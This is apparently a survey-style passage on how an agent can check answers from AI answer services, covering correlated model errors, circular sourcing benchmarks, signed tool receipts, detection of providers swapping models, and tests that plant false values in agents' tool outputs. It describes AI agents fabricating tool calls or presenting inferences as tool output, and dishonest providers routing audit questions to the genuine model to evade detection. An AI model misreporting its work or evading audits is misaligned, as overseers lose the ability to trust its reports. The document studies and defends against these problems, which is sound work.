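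Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Shared training text is hard to isolate as the cause, because some wrong answers seem right to anyone who half knows a subject. The cause matters little for a calling agent, since a shared misconception produces false agreement whatever its source.

Services that search the web can also find the same pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Together, the services cited 26,266 different web addresses. Their individual totals add up to 27,264, so fewer than 4% of the addresses can have been cited by more than one service, though this figure misses pages that two services cited under slightly different addresses. But at least 16% of the websites were cited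 by more than one service.

An agent that compares the links from two services will therefore usually find different pages. This is weak evidence of independence, because different pages can repeat the same source. In the purchasing case, one service might cite a press release and the other a news site that rewrote it. The services would share no links, but both June dates would come from that release.

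A shared origin can also be a page that an AI wrote. If one service invents a date and someone publishes its answer on a trade blog, another service can find the blog and return the date with a citation. The two services then agree because the second is repeating the first one's mistake.

### How often models share errors

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. The link with accuracy held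 after the researchers allowed for company and architecture, so when the two best services are both wrong, they are more likely than weaker ones to give an agent the same wrong answer.

More recent tests found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap. But if each of the 15 models were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

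*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

If the errors in *n* estimates have correlation *r*, averaging the estimates reduces random error as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones would. By this formula, the three forecasting models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. On its main set of questions, errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated estimates from one model had a correlation of 0.91,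 so 30 were worth about 1.1. On another set, the correlation between different models was lower, at 0.37, but 30 estimates were still worth fewer than three independent ones.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a pool of 15 leading models, every model was wrong on 3.3% of the questions in a mixed set and 3.0% in a harder set. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations (0.46 and 0.38 respectively) predicted only 0.11% and 0.5%. The gap remained when the pool had just one model from each provider. These rates come from 16 and 6 questions, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key would also make every model look wrong. Even so, unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than the pairwise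 correlations suggest.

### Does a different model family help?

An agent might try to avoid shared errors by asking models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether this works with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on five sets of true and false claims. They use the term *false agreement* for cases where two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is:

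*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two services each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, the same as when one service copies the other half the time. When two services have equal error rates, the correlation has the same effect in the calculation as the copying probability.

Gorbett and colleagues used small classifiers called probes to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But false agreement was only slightly less common in different-family pairs, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was slightly more common, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

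Under the formula, accuracy can matter more than family. Two services that each err 10% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36, have a false agreement rate of 4.2%. Replacing the second service with an equally accurate one from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers the rate to 3.3%. Replacing it with one that errs only 5% of the time, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers the rate to 2.9%. However, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, so the more accurate service may help less in practice.

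Tests by Gorbett and colleagues and tests of the 15 leading models found error correlations of 0.26 to 0.46. If two services had correlations in that range and were each right 90% of the time, their agreement would raise the probability that a claim is correct from 90% to about 94–96%. This estimate is rough because the tests used fixed claims and benchmark questions. Services that search could share more errors if they read the same page, or fewer if they read the primary source.

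Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no correct answers. The agent asks each service about a claim and its opposite, such as whether the certificate dates from before 1 June 2024 and whether it dates from 1 June or later. Exactly one is true, so if both services accept both claims, they share an error. However, the check misses services that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their replies look like correct ones. On the models' written answers, with a correction for a tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of false agreements, depending on the data. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false.

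### AI-written pages as sources

The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a detection program to check 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. The program found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%, but that figure is less certain because Pew could find a publication date for only 10–15% of the pages in each sample.

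In samples from early 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with 4.6% on .org and about 1% on .edu and .gov. The detection program also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so the .edu and .gov rates may be mostly false alarms.

AI answer services do cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could read the text of 19,154 of the pages that four services cited, and a detection program classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because the program flagged none of 200 texts written by people but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-written news.

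The 25 sites the services cited most often accounted for 24% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Most of those pages came from sites the services rarely cited. An agent should therefore be more suspicious when the second source for a claim is an obscure site, as it often is for claims about a supplier of pump housings.

The audit did not test whether these AI-written pages were accurate. Even an accurate page may give a calling agent no new evidence. If a model wrote the page from the supplier's press release, the extra link in the answer gives the agent no further reason to believe the date.

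### Five pages that rest on one guess

An agent may count sources as separate confirmation even when it can see that they copy one another. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave each model five web pages about an invented subject, marked with which page cited which, and asked how well established a claim was. In one example, four pages gave the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C and all cited the fifth. The fifth was a blog post by someone melting scrap in a garage, who had no thermometer reading and called the figure a hunch. GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was "well established, as it is widely documented across multiple sources".

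The benchmark has 100 such weak-origin scenarios in 20 subject areas. The origin is an anonymous forum guess, a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit, an article from a content farm, or fiction that later pages presented as fact. In some scenarios the pages form a single chain, and in others they all cite the origin directly. In the rest, two chains look separate but lead back to the same page.

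A model could score well by doubting everything, so 96 of the scenarios have a matching control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. For Karneth bronze, the records include a laboratory measurement and an entry in an alloy registry. Claude Opus wrote the scenarios, and GPT-5.5 checked that they were sound and that it had no prior knowledge of the claims. About 40% of first drafts failed these checks.

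Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled whether each answer presented the claim as established fact. Five people also labelled 72 of the answers, and their majority label on this point matched the model's every time.

The middle columns of the table show the results of this test. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which only the links between the pages changed.

| Model | Weak-origin claims presented as fact (of 100) | Controls presented as fact | Links test: one origin (of 100) | Links test: two origins (of 100) |
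|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100% | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97% | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100% | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79% | 53 | 62 |
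| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 50 |

Seven models presented between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as fact, and the other five presented at most 5% that way. Those five still accepted most of the controls, so they were not doubting everything. Among the wrong answers from the six models with the highest error rates, 79% gave agreement among several sources as the reason.

### When only the links change

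The weak-origin pages differ from the controls in two ways. They share an origin, and that origin is usually poor and may be an admitted guess. To separate these differences, Jiao and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page had the same neutral style. The scenarios in each pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages relied on one origin or two.

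Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively when the claim had two origins instead of one. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as fact in 4 cases with one origin and 93 with two. Opus was the most cautious of the three, never doing so with one origin and doing so in only half of the cases with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which the researchers tested separately, behaved much like GPT-5.5, with 18 cases for one origin and 99 for two.

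Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet scored almost perfectly in the main test, but here they accepted most of the claims that rested on one origin. They had been cautious earlier because of the wording of the origin pages. When the researchers rewrote those pages to present each figure as a personal guess, no model accepted more than 4 of 100 claims, regardless of the links. Real press releases and trade directories seldom present their figures as guesses, so the links test is probably the better guide to how these models would treat them.

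Some models present weak claims as fact even when they can see how the sources cite one another. GPT-4o-mini did so in 22 of 30 scenarios after researchers gave it a full map of which page cited which, but in none when they told it what type of source the claim rested on. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised a weak or circular origin in 97 of 100 scenarios, but it still presented 72 of the claims as fact in ordinary answers. An agent may therefore learn more by asking a service how many independent primary sources support a claim than by asking whether the claim is well established. In a test of 13 models, each counted correctly in at least 25 of 30 cases that included one primary record and several copies. But when there was no primary record, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered zero in only 3 of 30 cases.

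### Passing on a verdict about the sources

The handoff test resembles a setup in which a parent agent receives only a sub-agent's report. One model read the pages and wrote a short briefing, and the model that wrote the final answer saw the briefing but not the pages. In some versions, the answering model also received a label that classed the sources as independent, resting on one unverified origin, circular or unknown. The table shows the number of weak claims presented as fact, out of 100 for each model.

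| Answering model | With its own briefing | With its own briefing and label | With Claude Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

The four models presented 326 of 400 weak claims as fact when they had only their own briefings. When they had Opus's correct verdict, they avoided the error in all 400 cases and still accepted all 384 controls. The improvement came from the label, because the models also avoided every error when they received Opus's label with their own briefing, which was usually confident. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field. When Opus explained the sources in its own prose, the models also avoided the errors, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 controls because the explanations sometimes added unnecessary doubts.

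The answering models followed wrong labels as readily as correct ones. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the verdicts, it mislabelled 41 of the 100 weak scenarios as independent. The four models then presented the claim as fact in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. The handoff therefore moves the problem to the model that reads the sources. Nine of the 20 models tested in that role labelled every scenario and control correctly, including the small gpt-5-mini, which cost about $1.40 per 1,000 scenarios. Others made the opposite error to GPT-4.1-mini and were useless. Mistral-7B, for example, labelled all the weak scenarios correctly only because it called almost everything weak.

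The percentages may not carry over to the web. All the subjects were invented, and the pages had placeholder addresses, which led Claude Sonnet to doubt some of the controls. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new scenarios, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that had done well still did well and those that had done badly still did badly, but the error rates changed. For example, GPT-4o-mini's fell from 96% to 37% and 47%. Each handoff also carried only one claim, whereas a real report may contain dozens with different origins.

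The task was easier than most real searches because every page showed which other pages it cited. A news site that rewrites a press release may not mention the release. The original source may also be missing from the search results. In a small trial with 30 scenarios, only the original source carried a warning. GPT-4o-mini presented 2 weak claims as fact when the results included that source and 23 when they didn't. For Claude Haiku, the count rose from 0 to 5.

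Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, including a false story about who invented the toaster. Given only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as fact in 12 cases and Claude Opus in 1. When a page explaining or debunking the claim's origin was added, GPT-4o-mini did so in 1 case and Claude Opus in none. For ten of the cases, they instead added the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim began. GPT-4o-mini still presented the claim as fact in seven of those ten and counted the edit as another source that agreed. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and the models may have recognised some of the stories from training.

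### What counts as independent confirmation

A second answer confirms the first if it would probably have differed if the first had been wrong. In the purchasing case, a second service that relied on the June press release, or on a news story based on it, would have returned June whatever the true date was. A service that read the register would have returned 12 May. The agent therefore needs to know where each service got its date, which it can't establish just by checking that both sets of links work and support the date.

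The agent should trace each answer to its origin and count answers from the same origin as a single answer. The origins must also be credible. Two bloggers who separately guess the same date are independent, but neither has any evidence about the certificate.

The agent should also ask the second service its question without mentioning the first answer. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, models with enough evidence to answer correctly sometimes repeated a wrong answer from another agent's message. For example, the agent should ask "When did the certification body issue this certificate?" rather than "Can you confirm that the certificate dates from June 2024?", which gives the second service a date to repeat.

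An agent learns more from checking a different source than from asking a different model about the same one. A second model from another company may catch the first model's misreading of a press release, but it cannot find a date that the release does not contain. A single model that reads both the press release and the register can find the conflict between them, though it may misread both in the same way. When a mistake would be serious, the agent can have a different model read the register, or it can check the entry directly.

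For some facts, a single record is better evidence than any number of matching answers. The certification body decides when a certificate takes effect, so its register outweighs ten services that repeat a press release. The body's PDF of the certificate would expose a typing error in the register, but both could repeat a mistake in the body's own files. A dated report from the auditor who inspected the northern plant would be more independent evidence.

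An agent often cannot trace where the answers came from. In that case, it should treat matching answers as roughly one answer and keep its confidence close to the 90% that a single service would justify. Disagreement is still useful, because it means at least one service is wrong.

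## Can an agent establish where an answer came from?

To count independent origins, an agent needs to know which documents each service used, what the service did to them, which model wrote the answer, and whether anyone has altered the record since. A reply may answer only one of these questions. In the purchasing case, the link to the press release identifies a document, but it doesn't show that a model inferred the June date, or which model it was.

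| Question | What a calling agent usually sees | What the service could disclose | What the service could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents did the service use? | Links, and sometimes every address consulted | The passages the model read, with the time of retrieval | That it recorded these passages, but not that the model relied on them |
| What did it do to them? | Some or all of the search queries | A log of every search, summary and handoff | Which tool calls ran and what they returned, if trusted software signs a receipt for each |
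| Which model wrote the answer? | At most a model name | The exact version and settings | That a particular model produced the output, at a cost too high for leading models |
| Has anyone altered the record? | Nothing | A digital signature on the record | That the record has not changed since the signing, but not that it was complete or true |

### Logs, judgements and self-reports

An *execution trace* records an agent's searches, tool calls, messages and other steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on such traces and on linking claims to evidence. It distinguishes what influenced an answer from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause the agent to place an order, even though the note isn't evidence for anything.

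The links in a trace also differ in reliability. An answer service's software can log that the service opened the press release, but a person or a model has to judge afterwards whether the press release supports the June date. A citation written by the model is a self-report, which the survey treats as the weakest kind of link. The model's written reasoning is also a self-report, and it can leave out a note that the model acted on. To learn whether the press release changed the answer, someone would have to remove it and run the service again, which a calling agent usually can't do with an outside service.

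In a catalogue of 25 entries, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance, from retrieved evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and any later repairs. The RAG benchmarks label evidence but release no tool calls or memory, while the security benchmarks release tool calls but don't label the evidence for individual claims. A service could therefore do well on both kinds of benchmark even though neither checks whether its log shows how it arrived at its citations.

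Completeness is especially hard to test because a missing step leaves no entry. The survey suggests comparing a system's trace with one from a reference system that records everything. The researchers built their collection outwards from 15 chosen works, so they may have missed a more complete benchmark. They also rated the benchmarks without an independent second rater.

### Different citations on each run

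An agent that did not save a service's links cannot reliably recover them by asking again. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same questions to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. The questions covered bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear, with 200 on each topic.

For each pair of replies to the same question, Sielinski divided the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in either. If two replies each cite three websites and share two of them, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

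| Service | Median overlap, by topic | Pairs with identical websites | Pairs with no website in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29–0.31 | 0.01–0.10% | 0.4–1.6% |
| SearchGPT | 0.33–0.40 | 5.3–8.0% | 6.1–8.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3.3–4.7% | 1.1–2.4% |

Changes to the web explain little of this variation. Sielinski compared the text of cited pages from one day to the next and found that most pages from the leading websites had stayed the same. The mix of cited websites also shifted between runs only ten minutes apart. Replies would overlap even less in the individual pages they cite, since two replies can cite different pages of the same website.

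The study covered only shopping-style questions and did not test whether the answers changed along with the citations. A question about one supplier's certificate has fewer relevant pages, so its citations might vary less. Still, if the purchasing agent asks again and receives a link to the register, it learns something about the certificate but not what the first answer was based on. To keep a record of that, it has to save the links, and ideally the page text, when the first reply arrives.

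### Sending a record with each claim

A service or sub-agent could attach a source record to every claim instead of sending plain prose. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tests whether such records protect claims as agents pass them along. Cao and Dou chose claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the dataset's Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim passed through five agents, and every agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next. The agents received no new evidence, so they had nothing to verify the claims against.

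In the plain-text version, an agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other version, it received and returned a structured record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of its handoffs. The experiment used five small open models. Some chains used one model throughout, and a mixed chain used all five in a fixed order. Cao and Dou ran each claim three times in each chain.

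Cao and Dou compared every output with the original claim, using a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. An output counted as equivalent to the claim if each appeared to imply the other. They set the model's thresholds using 145 outputs whose labels a person had checked. They also measured the share of statements in each output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported. The table shows the results for the mixed chain.

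| Stage and model | Plain text: equivalent to original | Plain text: unsupported statements | Record: equivalent to original | Record: unsupported statements | Record: all source information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3 8B | 93.5% | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 2. Gemma 3 4B | 90.3% | 7.1% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3. Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 4. Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 46.6% | 95.8% | 2.7% | 64.6% |
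| 5. Granite 3.3 8B | 31.3% | 59.0% | 95.7% | 2.9% | 99.9% |

By the end of the plain-text chain, 28.9% of outputs kept the claim but added to it, 20.7% contradicted it, 6.7% kept only part of it and 12.3% lost it without contradicting it. Nobody had established whether the claim was true, so an output that contradicted it was not necessarily false.

Claims changed less in the chains that used one model throughout. The share of equivalent outputs fell from 74.7% after the first agent to 62.7% after the fifth with plain text, and from 98.1% to 97.0% with records.

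The steep fall in the mixed chain may be due more to the models than to the number of handoffs. Qwen, which always came first, kept the meaning in 93.5% of its outputs, compared with an average of 74.7% for all five models at the first stage. Most of the fall came at the handoff to Mistral. Because the order never changed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a model from the effect of its position.

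The format of the record could explain much of its benefit. An agent that has to summarise a single sentence will tend to rewrite it, but one that has to fill in a field for the claim can copy it. The first three agents in the mixed chain seem to have copied the claims, since their outputs showed no measurable change in meaning. Mistral kept the meaning of 95.8% of the claims even though it damaged or dropped some of the source information in 35.4% of its records.

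A fairer comparison would include a chain that passed the claim in the same structured format without any source information. Cao and Dou leave it to future work to determine which parts of the record help. A fixed field that keeps a certification date unchanged would be useful to a purchasing agent regardless of why it works. But the experiment provides no evidence that the agents understood the support status or became more cautious because of it. In Jiao and colleagues' handoff test, which is better evidence on that point, the models followed wrong labels as readily as correct ones.

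The 99.9% in the last row comes from comparing each agent's output with the information that agent had received, not with the original record. So it also doesn't mean that nearly every record survived the whole chain.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

An agent can fill in a source record falsely, for example by reporting a search that never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* proposes a defence called NabaOS. It relies on the *runtime*, the ordinary software that carries out an agent's tool calls. When a user asks for emails from Alice, the system works as follows:

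1. The runtime receives the request.
2. It calls the email tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the senders' names. The receipt also contains a *hash* of the input and one of the output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key.
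3. The runtime gives the model the request, the tool's output and the receipt's number, but not the key.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, tool output, an inference or a report that nothing was found. It also gives the number of the receipt that supports the claim.
5. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.
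6. The user receives the answer with a trust level for each claim or paragraph.

The test used 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 correct ones in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
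| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A cited web page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. The best rival method, a small classifier, caught 68% of the errors with 10% false alarms. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91% for NabaOS, but the six types of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their detection rates, which is 87%. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones. For instance, a misleading paraphrase can agree with every fact on the receipt.

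The printed formula for the signature covers only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It leaves out the result count, although according to the text a changed count would invalidate the signature. To detect a changed count, someone would need to keep the tool's original output, check it against the hash and count the results again.

The design also uses the same secret key to create signatures and to check them, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. A single key is enough to protect a user from the model's mistakes when the user trusts the runtime. A calling agent at another company would need a *public-key signature*, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create. Even then, the service could sign a false receipt or leave out a search.

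The purchasing agent's runtime can issue receipts only for calls it makes itself. Its receipt would show that the answer service returned "June 2024", but not what the service had read. For outside agents, the paper proposes opening every cited address, repeating calculations, checking that dates are consistent and looking up important facts elsewhere. These checks add 200–500 milliseconds.

Most current records are unsigned. Wang and colleagues note that the tracing systems they reviewed, as described, write to logs that the operator could edit, shorten or reorder. Such a log helps a company debug its own agent, but it is weak evidence for an outsider. A service could publish a hash of the log's structure, which would expose later deletions and reordering without revealing private contents. But if the service withholds some entries for privacy, those may be the ones an outsider needs to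 check.

### Has the provider changed the model?

An agent that has measured a service's accuracy needs to know whether the same model is still answering. A provider can save money by sending requests to a smaller model or to a *quantized* version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider might also switch models unintentionally.

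*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined resellers that offer unofficial access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of them on eight models each. Its *fingerprinting* method sends a service a set of questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar.

The closest match was the wrong model in 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%). At two resellers, replies to GPT-5 requests most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which doesn't look like an attempt to cut costs. In a test on six services with known models, the method wrongly flagged the correct model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time.

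Fingerprinting correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. An agent that knows which model it is using therefore still needs to test the service that provides it.

Unannounced changes also occur at openly documented providers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. A sudden, lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the service has changed.

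Researchers who used the probabilities returned by AI services to detect changes in them found 37 suspected changes at seven providers and none among OpenAI's 19 services. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable services on the marketplace OpenRouter returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without these probabilities, which its developers ran on 131 services.

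A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only the text of the replies. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings and hidden instructions, which tend to shift all the replies together. The test adjusts for this shift, then counts the replies that still look unusual.

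The test used 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. When a provider replaced 10% of its replies with another model's, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But in one set-up, where an older Qwen model replaced a newer one of the same size, it never detected the 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

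The test requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. It also requires the text that the model received, which for an answer service includes retrieved pages and instructions that the calling agent doesn't have. A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test questions and send them to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. The purchasing agent's best option is probably to mix in ordinary questions about certificates it has already checked and watch for a change in accuracy.

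### The cost of proving which model ran

Cryptography could replace such statistical evidence with proof. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to its model, a code that fixes the model's internal numbers, or weights, without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it from a given input. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show this without revealing the weights.

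Checking such a proof is quick, but creating it typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original computation, because every elementary step needs computationally intensive cryptographic operations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that creating a proof takes around 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

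Anchuri and colleagues propose checking only a sample of the computation. The server commits to every intermediate value the model calculated. The client then picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it and the model's true weights. It picks one of those feeding values at random, checks it in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the input. The client must follow a whole path because two models' values often differ clearly only in the later layers, so a single check in an early layer could miss a substituted model.

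This cuts the time needed to create the proof from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method detected every substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model. But it doesn't prove that every step was correct, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. It suits repeated use, where it will eventually catch a provider that cheats often.

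Other researchers are extending proofs to larger models and longer answers. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), recent systems can prove a whole generated text at once instead of starting a new proof for every token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial services. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs for models ranging in size from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, with only a single run of the latter.

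In that work, the developers had to convert each model's numbers into a simpler form before they could prove anything. In early experiments, the conversion was too coarse and the small model TinyLlama produced nonsense. A proof can therefore be valid for a converted model that behaves quite differently from the advertised one.

A proof about an answer service's model would not show where the model's input came from. The service could give the genuine model a fabricated press release and correctly prove that the model derived the June date from it. To rule this out, the calling agent would also need evidence that the service fetched the press release from the supplier's website.

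### Authentic records of false claims

In the purchasing case, the June date would still be a wrong guess even if the answer service had a signed record proving that it fetched the real press release, that the advertised model wrote the reply, and that nobody had altered the record since.

In the NabaOS test, 98.7% of the claims in the highest trust category were correct. The rest were mostly wrong because a tool had returned wrong data, which the receipt recorded accurately. In Cao and Dou's chains, a perfectly preserved record still described a claim that nobody could verify. Wang and colleagues also caution against taking proof that a trace is authentic as evidence that its contents are correct.

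The record would still help the purchasing agent, because it would show that the service had never opened the register. But even if the certification body signed its register entry, the signature would prove only that the body had published the entry, which could still contain a date that a clerk had mistyped.

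## Do agents accept wrong answers from their tools and sub-agents?

Even a perfect record of an answer's origin can contain a wrong date, so an agent sometimes has to catch an error by using what it already knows or noticing that a value looks implausible. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of how often agents fail to do this. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a sub-agent, and a *code executor*, which runs a program the agent has written and returns the output.

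### Planting false values

In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions, using as many queries as they liked within ten turns. Before the results reached the agent, another model rewrote them to support a false answer and removed the correct one, even from the web addresses. For a question about the German chancellor, one version supported a plausible false answer, the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. Others supported an unrelated answer ("11") or an invented one ("Teslan Fengrave").

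In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise three research papers or nineteenth-century novels. They could ask a sub-agent for a five-sentence summary of each, but never saw the documents. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, said that the Transformer relies on convolution instead of attention. In another version of the test, the researchers added a false claim and kept the true ones.

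The code test had 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. A version with larger errors used factors of up to 101.

The adoption rate covers only cases in which the false value reached the agent. To calculate the override rate, the researchers asked each question three times without the tool and kept the questions that the model answered correctly at least twice. If an answer service gives the purchasing agent false certification dates for 100 suppliers and the agent repeats 68 of them, the agent's adoption rate is 68%. If the agent can give the right date for 50 of those suppliers without the service but repeats the false date for 28 of those 50, its override rate is 56%.

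### How often the models repeated them

The table gives the results for plausible errors, which in the code test means the smaller factors.

| Model | Search: adoption | Search: override | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: override | Code: adoption | Code: override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 21.4% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7% | 44.1% | 35.5% | 22.7% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
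| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% | 75.2% | 42.2% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1% | 38.5% | 32.5% | 24.0% | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1% | 21.3% | 36.4% | 23.4% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0% | 30.0% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 48.6% | 22.5% | 14.1% | 20.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.9% | 69.8% | 61.4% | 49.0% | 21.0% | 14.9% |
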